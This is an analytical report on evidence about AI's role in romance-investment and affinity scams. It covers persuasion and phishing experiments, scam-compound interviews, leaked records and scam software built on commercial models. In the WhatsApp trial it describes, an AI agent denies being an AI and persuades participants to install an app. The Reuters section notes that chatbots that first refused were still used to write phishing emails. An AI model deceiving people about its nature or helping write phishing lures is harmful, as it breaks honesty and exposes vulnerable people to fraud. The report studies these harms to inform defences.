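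The results also depend on what researchers measure, because people change their ratings of a message more readily than their spending. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of an ad or speech, the tailored version still got better ratings, but people were not willing to pay significantly more.

Holding a conversation seems to help more than tailoring does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a single written message from the same model. A much smaller study by Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right, a scammer gains more from keeping a chat going than from knowing the victim's age and political party, although a long chat will reveal both.

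### Claiming to be one of the group

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) summarises an experiment that Abrams and colleagues published in 1990, in which participants heard other people give an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the wrong answer 32 percent of the time when no group identity was involved, 58 percent when it came from members of their own group, and 8 percent when it came from another group. The investment-club scam creates a similar situation, with a chat full of apparent peers who all agree.

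Recent experiments have given an AI system an identity and measured whether it becomes more or less persuasive. The evidence is mixed:

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party weakened its influence but did not eliminate it. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), telling American adults which country a model came from made no difference. Both experiments labelled software, and people may not feel kinship with a chatbot whatever its politics, so the results may not apply to scammers who claim to be people.

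*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of identity from the effect of argument. Its chatbot took on a party identity and a position on an issue that did not have to match, so a Democrat might talk with a "Republican" chatbot that agreed with them. A similar design could show how much more persuasive an investment pitch is when it seems to come from a fellow believer, but this experiment was about hostility between parties.

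404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the Zurich bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 of the comments and describes users' objections to bots that claimed professional authority or aligned themselves with racial, religious or political groups. The researchers assigned the type of AI comment at random but not the invented identities, so how much the identities contributed to the bots' success is unknown. Dearden's survey about the stockbroker and the fellow churchgoer has the same flaw.

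There is extensive evidence on AI's ability to fit an argument to a reader, and it mostly points to small gains. The evidence on faked membership is thin and indirect. Faked membership may still be dangerous, because it probably matters most before any argument begins, when someone decides whether to accept a message from a stranger. Nearly all the experiments paid people to read or talk, so they could not measure that decision. Their results help estimate the formula's share of repliers who pay, but provide almost no evidence about the share of people who reply.

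### What a small gain is worth to a fraudster

Participants in most of these experiments risked nothing of their own. Even the financial task in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) asked people to divide an imaginary $1,000 among fictional funds. Handing over savings is a much harder step than changing an answer on a rating scale.

Attention is also easier to get in an experiment than in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the shift from one openly persuasive conversation. A romance-investment scam also runs for weeks, but it ends in an open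 pitch to someone who has come to trust the sender, so neither figure is a good estimate of its effect.

An average effect too small to matter in politics can still be profitable for a scammer. With the invented figures used earlier, the scammer keeps $14,000 from each victim, and a million approaches produce 200 victims. If tailoring raised that number by 5 percent, in line with the gain Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the scammer would get ten more victims and another $140,000. Researching and tailoring every message at four cents each would cost $40,000, leaving $100,000 in extra profit. In an experiment with 77,000 participants, the same effect would produce less than one extra victim.

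The gain could be bigger because victims are unusually susceptible. For example, if susceptibility follows a bell curve and only the most susceptible 200 people in a million pay, making everyone 0.12 standard deviations more susceptible would raise that number to about 310. That shift is the size of the donation gain in Caffier's second experiment. But people that susceptible might believe a generic pitch just as readily, in which case tailoring would add nothing. Average opinion scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

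## Experiments that imitate scams

A few research teams have gone beyond opinion scales by imitating a scam and counting how many people did what a scammer would want, such as installing an app, picking a fraudulent investment or opening a link.

### A week on WhatsApp

The trial closest to a romance-investment scam comes from Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed compound insiders. They enrolled 32 people, mostly from a university community, in what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each participant texted with two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent, but participants thought both were people.

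Both partners followed a week-long plan adapted from scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. The agent ran on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with added software that helped it remember earlier days and text the way people do. It denied being an AI when asked. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a scammer's fake trading platform.

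The 22 people who finished scored the AI higher than the human partner on an average of several trust scales (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and feeling connected, but it was small enough to be chance for whether the partner would keep a promise. Participants sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and one called chatting with it "almost addictive". About 46 percent installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18 percent for the human partner's app.

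*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites the 46 and 18 percent as direct evidence that AI "already outperforms human operators" at building trust and winning compliance. Twenty-two people are too few to support a claim that strong. The percentages represent about ten people and four, and the same people dealt with both partners. Those who installed both apps or neither favoured neither partner, so only those who installed exactly one app count in the comparison. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of those people would be equally likely to have chosen either app. An exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption.

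The answer depends on how many people installed both apps, and Gressel and colleagues don't report that number in the paper or its appendices. These are the possibilities:

| Installed both apps | Only the AI's | Only the person's | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but don't name a test. It passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if everyone who complied with the person also complied with the AI. That is plausible, since some people will comply with almost anyone. But if the two decisions were independent, about two people would have installed both, which gives a p of 0.11.

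The person also recommended a puzzle app, whereas the AI recommended a productivity app. Two days before asking this favour, the AI's persona had prepared for it by mentioning that it was helping a friend improve the app. Some of the participants, most of whom were university-educated, may also have had more use for a productivity app. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have ruled out that explanation.

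The human partners were weak substitutes for scam workers. They came from the university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. Compound workers have months of practice and face punishment if they miss a quota. Gressel and colleagues say real scammers would probably have done better.

Other features of the design probably raised both rates. Participants had to chat every day, so nobody could ignore the stranger's first message, as most people presumably do with real scammers. The partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, so a university had in effect vouched for them, and some participants may have thought that installing the app was part of the study. Ten of the 32 participants dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest, so those who stayed probably enjoyed the chats more than most people would.

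Still, a gang that wants to replace a $100 conversation with a $10 one only needs the AI to do nearly as well as its workers. In this trial, the AI was ahead of people following the same plan on every measure, and the models it used are now well behind the best.

After the survey, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, because people reinterpret oddities once they know the answer. But if there had been nothing to notice, about 11 would have been right by chance. Participants apparently had clues but no strong reason to act on them. One participant asked the partner whether it was an AI and accepted the denial. A warning might give people a reason to act on such clues, although comparing an AI with a person is easier than judging one stranger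 alone.

### Polished pitches and imaginary money

Many investment scams begin with a social media post instead of a long chat. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024) reports an experiment with such posts, which the consultancy ran with the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the province's market regulator. In the experiment, 2,010 Canadian adults divided an imaginary $10,000 among six posts, three for legitimate investments and three for scams. Participants had to invest all of it, and part of their pay depended on how their choices performed over a simulated year.

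The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw conventional scams modelled on real posts. The other three saw versions the researchers had improved with cheap AI tools, and two of those groups also got some protection.

| What the group saw | People | Average put into scams |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 |
| AI-enhanced scams, after a warning post | 511 | $4,771 |
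| AI-enhanced scams, with warning labels | 489 | $3,682 |

The OSC's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, reports that people put 22 percent more into the AI-enhanced scams than into the conventional ones. (One line of the full report mistakenly gives 2 percent.) Splitting the money evenly among the six posts would have put $5,000 into scams. People put slightly less than that into the conventional scams and slightly more into the AI-enhanced ones, so they weren't good at spotting either kind. They also didn't have the option of keeping their money, as a sceptical person normally would.

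The 22 percent combines the effects of three changes. AI corrected the grammar and formatting of the first post and made its pitch more attractive. The second became an advertisement for an AI trading algorithm, and the third became an AI-generated video in which a supposed industry expert recommended a cryptocurrency. The experiment can't show which change mattered most. All three conventional posts contained grammar or formatting errors, so a competent human copywriter could have achieved some of the gain. Everyone in a group saw the same posts, so none of the gain came from tailoring posts to individuals.

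The averages in the report's appendix suggest that errors had been helping careful investors spot scams, so removing the errors harms those investors most. Among people who saw conventional scams, those who answered all three finance questions correctly put $1,174 less into scams than those who got every question wrong. Among people who saw AI-enhanced scams, the difference was $410. Existing investors put less than non-investors into the conventional scams but slightly more into the AI-enhanced ones. Only about 8 percent of participants got every question wrong, so these comparisons are noisy, and the researchers treat their subgroup results as leads for further work.

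The warning post is an example of psychological inoculation, which exposes people to a weak version of a trick so that they recognise it later. Before seeing the feed, people read a post from a trusted source, such as a regulator, that showed an example scam and listed common warning signs. This cut the money going into scams by 10 percent. Even so, warned people put more money into AI-enhanced scams than unwarned people put into conventional ones.

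Labels from a simulated browser plug-in cut the money going into scams by 31 percent. They marked risky posts in yellow or red and showed the estimated chance that each was a scam. The colour made no clear difference to how much people invested.

The plug-in's results are probably close to a best case, because it flagged all three scams and a real detector would miss some. Labels on other posts could even make a missed scam more convincing. The Behavioural Insights Team's literature review describes an "implied truth effect", in which people find unlabelled posts more believable when other posts carry labels.

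The researchers also had the plug-in put a yellow label on one of the legitimate posts, because it shared a feature with scams. The published totals imply that this post received about $1,060, while the two unlabelled legitimate posts received about $2,630 each. Some of that gap may come from differences in what the posts offered, but a false alarm could cost an honest business a lot.

The labels may have worked better than the earlier warning because people saw them while they were deciding. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. In its simulated scam calls, people who received warnings from a language model were the most suspicious in the late stages, when the caller applied pressure or asked for money. The effect of a single alert faded sooner. But the researchers had said beforehand that the call might be fraudulent, so participants already had most of the information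 a warning needs to convey.

### Who opens the message

Phishing trials, unlike the WhatsApp trial, measure how many people respond to an unexpected email. They are therefore the best available evidence on r, the share of people who answer a scammer, although clicking a link takes less commitment than writing back.

The early evidence came from a small trial in 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version and reports on the same 101 people. In the control group, 12 percent clicked on an adapted spam email. The rate was 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI emails and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had helped with. With about 25 people in each group, 54 percent is 13 or 14 clicks, so a sizeable difference between the AI and the experts could easily have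 gone unnoticed.

The AI wrote to each person individually, while the experts seem to have sent one email to their whole group. The original paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, describes such group emails as effective against small groups when the attacker knows a few facts about their members. If the experts did send group emails, tailoring to the group worked as well as tailoring to the individual in this experiment. That suits affinity fraud, where the fraudster already knows what the members have in common.

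*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger test on the 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers searched the web for each email address and had open-weight models turn the results into a profile and then an email, at a cost of about three cents. About 10 percent of the recipients clicked, compared with 3.7 percent for a generic email written by an AI and 4.1 percent for one written by people. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate.

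That comparison mixes different kinds of people. Only employees with public information online could get a personalised email, and most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the search found nothing. Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information. These are the click rates for employees with public information, by the length of the profile the models wrote about them:

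| Profile | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Averaged over the three rows, the click rate was about 10.4 percent for personalised emails, 6.8 percent for the generic AI email and 4.9 percent for the human one. Personalisation raised clicks by about half over the generic AI email and doubled them over the human one. These ratios are rough, because each figure for a generic email comes from about 100 people and a handful of clicks.

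Even the smaller gain would matter to a scammer. In the earlier invented example, where a model does all the work and 2 percent of members reply, raising replies to 3 percent would cut the smallest community worth attacking from about 200 members to about 130. That assumes the extra people who reply are as likely to pay as the others, which they may not be.

The AI's emails worked least well on people with long profiles, which the researchers had not expected. They found that models given more material reworded more of it and risked losing important details or adding wrong ones. People with a large public presence might also be warier of strangers, but they were only slightly less likely to click on the generic emails.

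A senior researcher with phishing expertise did much better than the AI, spending five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing each email. Of the 99 emails that arrived, 24 got a click. AI and experts tied in the 2024 trial, but under very different conditions. Heiding and colleagues used a strong commercial model on students and other people with university ties. Czybik and colleagues used open-weight models, which they deliberately did not optimise, on staff whose university had sent them anti-phishing advice a week before the first emails. Better models would probably narrow the gap, but no trial has yet tested the strongest models of 2026.

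AI is still more cost-effective for a long list of targets. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a person's seven minutes of work on each target costs $2.33, almost 80 times the AI's three cents, for 2.4 times as many clicks. For a community of 200 people, a person would spend about 23 hours, at a cost of $467, and get about 48 clicks, compared with 20 for the AI. If each extra click were worth anything close to the $140 that the average replier brought in the earlier example, the extra clicks would be worth far more than the person's wages. So skilled human writers may keep their advantage longest in small communities.

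### Older volunteers and the 11 percent

For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters and a Harvard researcher, Fred Heiding, tested AI-written phishing emails on older Americans, a common target of scammers. The reporters obtained dozens of emails from five chatbots, some of which refused at first, and chose nine that seemed most likely to fool people. Heiding sent a selection to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve, or 11 percent, clicked on a link.

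The article compares that with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their employees with 5.8 percent of their simulated scam emails. But the 11 percent is a share of people, while the 5.8 percent is a share of emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that the volunteers received 268 emails, about two and a half each, and clicked on 12 of them, or 4.5 percent, which is slightly below Proofpoint's rate.

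The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective. Choosing the most persuasive emails probably raised the click rate. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers may also have been more cautious than usual, because they knew the study was about emails and received several within a few days. The trial does show that ordinary chatbots can write emails that some older people will click on. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on a discount offer told Reuters that he didn't need a discount and couldn't explain why he clicked.

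People who click also don't necessarily lose money. The same man had once given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

### Borrowing a relationship

Trials in which people judge emails give some idea of which details make them trust a stranger. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated AI-written phishing emails that they knew were fake. The emails used four levels of detail. The lowest used only the person's workplace, and the highest added the name of a colleague and a project they shared. Each extra level raised how convincing people found an email by 2.4 points out of 100. It also raised the odds that they said they would click by 28 percent, which roughly doubles the odds from the lowest level to the highest.

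Emails from a named person who mentioned the colleague did better than emails from a department. Such a mention is a small version of the endorsements that affinity fraudsters seek. But the model chose the senders, so Francia and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. Wrong or vague details made people more suspicious, which may help explain the AI's poor results with long profiles in the German trial.

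In a separate user study, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails that were more personal and came from more credible senders. Romantic lures were among those that raised the most suspicion, which may be why romance-investment scammers talk with their targets for weeks before mentioning money.

Czybik and colleagues also cite a university experiment by Bethany and others on lateral phishing, in which the attacker writes from inside the organisation, typically through a colleague's hijacked account. In that experiment, AI-written emails could match human-written ones. Lateral phishing is closer still to affinity fraud, but the attacker uses a colleague's trusted position for a single message, while the Baptist Foundation's representatives relied on years of acquaintance.

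None of these trials used trust that a real community had built up. Each participant dealt with the scammer alone. No pastor recommended the investment, no friend had already received a payment, and no chat group of fake members agreed with the expert. In the WhatsApp trial, the nearest thing to an endorsement came from the university.

Ethics rules explain much of the gap. Researchers can't take people's savings, and exploiting a congregation's trust in its pastor could damage that trust even if no money changed hands. But the German trial suggests a way to run such experiments. Its researchers worked inside the university's own phishing training, with the approval of its administration and staff representatives. A church or an investors' club could agree to something similar. Researchers would send its members a harmless investment pitch from an acknowledged outsider, from an outsider posing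 as a member, or with a leader's endorsement, and count how many asked for more information. Comparing the responses would separate the effect of shared membership from the effect of the pitch itself.

Such a trial would need about 430 people for each version of the pitch, or roughly 1,300 in all, to reliably detect a rise in the response rate from 5 to 10 percent. Most congregations have fewer members than that. Members would also talk to one another, so the researchers would have to give each community only one version and recruit many communities.

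## Interviews, leaked files and software from scam compounds

Much of what researchers know about how gangs run romance-investment scams comes from people who worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them against their will. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are purpose-built complexes with dormitories, and others are converted casinos or apartment blocks. A compound provides offices, food and lodging to several "companies", and each division of a company runs a particular scam.

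### First contact, trust-building and extraction

Workers begin by messaging large numbers of strangers, from dating and social media profiles or with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. When someone answers, the worker has a few conversations to learn the person's age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep voicing doubts, and keeps people who seem lonely and eager to talk.

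In Herley's account, the absurd story in Nigerian scam emails screened out skeptical people before anyone replied. Compound workers screen people after they reply, by asking questions, so their opening message can be believable.

Workers spend weeks or months building a victim's trust. They write every day, mirror the victim's interests and play a character who is usually rich, attractive and self-made. A survivor from Myawaddy, a Myanmar town on the Thai border, played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask much about the industry and a successful woman would not seem to be after their money. Workers copy many of their messages from scripts. In some companies, a separate team makes pictures to order, such as a photo of a beach holiday that a worker has described to a victim. One all-male team posed as soldiers and took video calls on a laptop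 with face-swapping software, which let them use a single persona on several victims at once.

When the victim agrees to invest, the worker hands the account to senior staff, who bring the victim onto a fake trading platform. The platform shows early gains and often pays out a small withdrawal, which works like the Baptist Foundation's interest cheques. The senior staff then press for larger sums. If the victim tries to take money out, the staff invent fees or freeze the account. They continue until the victim has nothing left or stops replying. In the interviews, 127 of the 145 insiders described such handovers to senior staff. Many low-level workers never saw the last stage, and one said, "I do not know how they cheat the money".

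Gressel and colleagues mapped one Myanmar division of about 300 people, using floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by people in its personnel department. About 87 percent of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, and the rest worked on extraction, management, money laundering and technical tasks. The paper's abstract gives 87 percent as the share of scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division. A company that ran shorter scams or bought its technology elsewhere could divide its staff differently.

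### What insiders said about AI

From late 2024 into 2025, the researchers also asked about AI in their interviews with 34 insiders. All 34 said their operations used ChatGPT every day, and 30 said they reached it through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

Workers copied text between ChatGPT and their chats with victims. They used it to translate, to draft replies based on the conversation history, and to polish rough drafts into the voice of, for example, an upper-class professional. One worker who spoke no English said "It is all ChatGPT now" and preferred it to Google Translate because it could vary the emotional tone.

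Gressel and colleagues called a use of AI "routine" if at least 75 percent of their 34 interviewees mentioned it, and "emerging" if fewer than 35 percent did. Translation, polishing text and face-swapped video calls were routine. Emerging uses included machine-written greetings, shared collections of successful prompts, and trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a system that handled all of the trust-building, and senior people still did the work of extracting money.

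How the researchers found their interviewees affects how far to trust these answers. Charities that help trafficking victims referred some, and the researchers found others through survivor networks and their own contacts. Of the 145 interviewees, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers spoke only to people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. The sample probably over-represents people who had escaped or whose families had bought them out, and under-represents staff who came willingly and stayed. Many interviewees were also describing a workplace they had already left, and because the tools change every few months, their accounts may be out of date.

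All 34 workers said they used ChatGPT. If they had been a random sample of compound workers, this would mean that at least about 92 percent of all workers used it. But people referred by the same charity may come from the same few companies, and thirty workers under three managers are closer to three independent observations than to thirty, so the true share could be lower. Low-level workers are also reliable sources only on the stages they worked on. They knew what they pasted into ChatGPT, but few would have known what it cost to automate a conversation. Gressel and colleagues don't break the 34 down by rank, so their finding that cost was the main barrier to automation may rest on very few people.

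To protect the interviewees, the researchers took notes instead of recording. Two researchers separately coded a shared set of interviews and mostly agreed. This shows that they interpreted the notes similarly, but not that the notes or the interviewees' memories were accurate.

### One worker's month

Leaked records avoid some of these problems because they were created while the scam was running. In June 2026 the Associated Press and FRONTLINE, an American public television documentary series, published an investigation based on tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photos. Their reporters also interviewed 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers.

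The Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) opens with Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once through dozens of profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. "Everyone is a robot there," he told the reporters in Malayalam. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a single month.

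The article calls all 50,000 people victims, but the great majority must have received only a greeting from him. The total comes to about 1,700 people a day, or two a minute through a 14-hour shift with no days off. Workers who expect a beating for missing a quota also have a reason to inflate such counts.

The two figures give a rough estimate of how many targets got into a conversation. If Koorimannil kept 100 chats going and each lasted the prescribed four days, he talked with about 750 people a month, or 1.5 percent of those he targeted. If all 100 chats were new every day, the share was 6 percent. The 2 percent reply rate invented for the profit formula falls within that range. However, he may also have taken over chats that other workers had started.

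His workload suggests that the invented price of $12 for a coerced worker's conversation was too high. If housing, feeding and guarding a worker cost $1,500 a month (also an invented figure), 750 conversations a month would cost $2 each. That makes the insiders' claim that forced labour was cheaper than a model more plausible. Compounds also make money from the workers themselves by charging inflated prices for basic amenities, and one insider told Gressel and colleagues that their family had paid $40,000 to get them out of Myanmar. A company that replaced its workers with a model would lose that income.

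Koorimannil's targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a pastry chef in Turkey, a port officer in Argentina and soldiers in Iraq, who had no community in common. His gang seems to have used AI to reach as many people in as many languages as possible. That is close to the opposite of studying one congregation until a stranger can pass as a member. Whether the gang could also do that depends largely on its software.

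### Software made for scam workers

Koorimannil worked with software built on American AI models. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* identifies two suites of such software, in which OpenAI's ChatGPT played the most prominent role, followed by Google's Gemini. Di Girolamo (2026) examined both suites in *Deceptive by Design*, a study done with the news agency for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats. Scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines told the investigators which tools they used. C4ADS then studied the vendors' websites, advertisements and company records, and downloaded two of the programs to examine their code.

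The first suite, 007TG, had 13 products for running large numbers of social media accounts and hiding who ran them. The analysis focuses on two of these and on a separate product, KT Smart Translation.

| Product | What it does | AI models | Basis for identifying the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRM Champion (007TG) | Shows chats from 15 platforms on one screen, drafts replies, tracks targets and passes them between workers | OpenAI's, possibly others | The vendor's published list of connections; the program's own code is encrypted |
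| CloudSeven (007TG) | Lets managers watch workers' screens and receive AI-written reports on them | More than 20 models and providers, including Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen | The program's code |
| KT Smart Translation | Translates chats in over 100 languages and suggests replies in character | ChatGPT and three other translation services; chatbots on GPT-4 and Gemini | The vendor's description and a trial copy, whose chatbot C4ADS asked |

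SCRM Champion resembles the customer-management software that sales departments use. A 2024 job advertisement for an engineer to build it listed features for checking whether a colleague had already talked to the same target and for sharing promising targets. Those features suit a scam in which one worker builds trust and another collects the money.

The languages of KT's menus may be better evidence of who its customers are than its advertising. Besides Chinese and English, they include Burmese, Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic, Oromo and Mizo, a language from a small part of north-eastern India. Romance-investment scammers probably target few wealthy people who read only Mizo, so the menus are presumably for the workers. The chatbots answer in Chinese by default, and an overseer can have any chat translated into Chinese at any time. Software like this lets a Chinese-speaking manager employ a worker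 from Ethiopia to court a victim in Germany, even if no two of them share a language.

Workers can give one KT chatbot background knowledge about a profession, which it retains and uses to suggest replies, so that someone with little schooling can pass as an engineer or a doctor. This lowers F in the profit formula, the cost of learning to sound like a member. Di Girolamo describes this use only for professions, but the same function would also work for imitating members of a church or a political movement.

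The evidence for which AI models these tools used varies in strength. SCRM Champion's connection to OpenAI is well supported because the vendor's own help pages list it. CloudSeven's code shows that the program can call more than 20 models and providers, but not which ones customers used, and C4ADS could not tell which models, if any, did the monitoring. The claim that KT's chatbot ran on GPT-4 is based on the chatbot's own answer, which is weak evidence because models often misidentify themselves. Several other features, such as an analysis of the target's changing emotions, appear only in the vendors' marketing.

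The sellers are hard to identify. A Malaysian founded 007TG in 2017, and Di Girolamo concludes that it was probably the same business as HiSeven, a Singapore marketing company that had a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese internet group's computing arm. Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace listed both of the 007TG products in the table. In December 2025, 007TG announced that hackers had crippled its servers and that it was closing. KT's stated operator is a Singapore company that does not appear in the country's register. KT advertises on Telegram and on at least six near-identical websites, with testimonials that attach invented names to other people's photographs, and customers can pay in cryptocurrency. An honest translation company would have little reason to do business this way, but that is only circumstantial evidence that the sellers knew who their customers were.

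OpenAI and Google told the Associated Press that they have robust programmes to stop scammers from abusing their tools. OpenAI banned three accounts after the reporters shared their findings. The effect of the bans depends on whether the accounts belonged to single scammers or to software vendors, each of whom may serve hundreds of workers. The reporters found no evidence that the American companies had broken the law, and they acknowledge that the software also has legitimate uses.

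### What OpenAI and the police have seen

AI companies can check what the workers said against what their users typed. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that mostly translated short chat messages from Chinese into Japanese or English and back again. Sometimes the users asked for a reply in a particular voice, such as a flirtatious young woman's, and supplied a biography in which she dabbled in online investment. This matches what the 34 insiders described, and neither they nor OpenAI's investigators had any reason to copy the other.

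The same group also commented publicly on strangers' posts, usually about golf and occasionally about politics. It chose men whose profiles suggested they were over 40, many of them in medical professions. This was ordinary targeted fraud, because the scammers did not rely on trust among golfers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. Its members used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to pose as police officers demanding fines. They also used it to run the business, including keeping records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations referred to escape attempts. This evidence supports the survivors' accounts of forced labour without relying on charities or memory.

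OpenAI estimates that the Poipet network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, whereas Koorimannil alone contacted some 50,000 people in a month. The difference is probably due more to OpenAI's limited view than to the size of the gang. The company sees the text that passes through the accounts it has identified, but not greetings that workers copy from a script, messages they translate with another service, or payments.

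Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) describes a visit to the Jin Zi Hui compound in south-eastern Cambodia, which its occupants deserted in January 2026. They left stacks of call scripts and handwritten notes, one of which suggests imagining a life with the victim that includes a yard, a cat and a daughter. The government reports finding over 3,700 computers and 11,000 mobile phones there, and the police in Phnom Penh displayed deepfake software from a scam compound. Cambodian officials showed journalists around to prove that they were cracking down, which is a reason for some caution about the equipment totals. But the paper notes fit the testimony that the compounds had added AI to their older methods without replacing them.

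### More conversations, but how much more money?

Interviews, leaked records, software and OpenAI's logs all indicate that scam compounds use AI for translation and for help with many chats at once. Both uses increase the number of people a worker can reach. There is much less evidence on whether they increase the gangs' income.

The only money figure tied to the software comes from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. At the reporters' request, it found that scammers who had bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to the Associated Press. Nobody knows how much they would have taken without the tools. The total is at most about 1 percent of the $10 billion that scam operations in Southeast Asia take from Americans alone each year, according to an estimate reported by Marketplace. Either the known buyers were a small part of the industry or TRM Labs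 could trace only some of their income.

OpenAI's figures have the same limit. The company thought that one group of accounts, which ran a dating scam against Indonesian men, was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many men the same people had defrauded before they had ChatGPT. In the Cambodian case from 2025, OpenAI also saw many failures. Some targets called it a scam, and some of the comments drew no response.

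An AI specialist who worked for one syndicate told Gressel and colleagues that language models save time and make scripts more convincing. The time saving is easy to believe, but the claim about persuasion is less certain because the specialist's job was to build such systems. The WhatsApp trial gives that claim some support.

The way the work is organised may keep income from rising as fast as output. In the Myanmar division, about 260 people passed conversations to a senior group of at most 40, who also had other duties. If AI doubled the number of victims ready to invest, the senior staff would have to work twice as fast or choose among the victims. They would probably choose the richest, so income would rise but not double.

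SCRM Champion produced performance reports on individual workers. A gang manager could get a fair measure of what a chatbot added by comparing these reports, and the money collected, from before and after its adoption. Koorimannil's records count the people he targeted. If the leaked files also contain dated records of payments, researchers could make the same comparison for his work.

### Running the scam without workers

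None of the insiders, reporters or company investigators, whose accounts run to October 2026, describes a gang whose AI agents run whole scams unaided. Many cybersecurity specialists fear that this will happen soon. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told the Associated Press that "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore", but he was describing where he thinks the industry is heading.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that gangs still want human workers. The Poipet network used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. Satellite images show at least 25 compounds in Myanmar that appeared or grew significantly after the army began demolishing KK Park, a large compound on the Thai border, in October 2025, according to Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. Some of this growth was relocation, because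 devices that had been active in KK Park turned up at one of the newer sites in January, but gangs that could do without workers would hardly have needed the new buildings.

But all of these sources depend on workers in some way. Survivors can describe only companies that employed them, and satellites can detect only sites large enough to house a workforce. OpenAI can see scammers only when they use its models, and an automated gang could run an open-weight model on its own computers. A gang that had replaced its chatters with AI would be the hardest kind to detect, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such gang exists.

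Compounds also have less reason than other scammers to automate, since Koorimannil's workload suggests a model might save them nothing. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes scam centres in prisons, apartments, villas and small offices, in Latin America, Africa and Europe as well as Southeast Asia. A few people working from a rented flat without a captive workforce would gain far more from a model that chats by itself.

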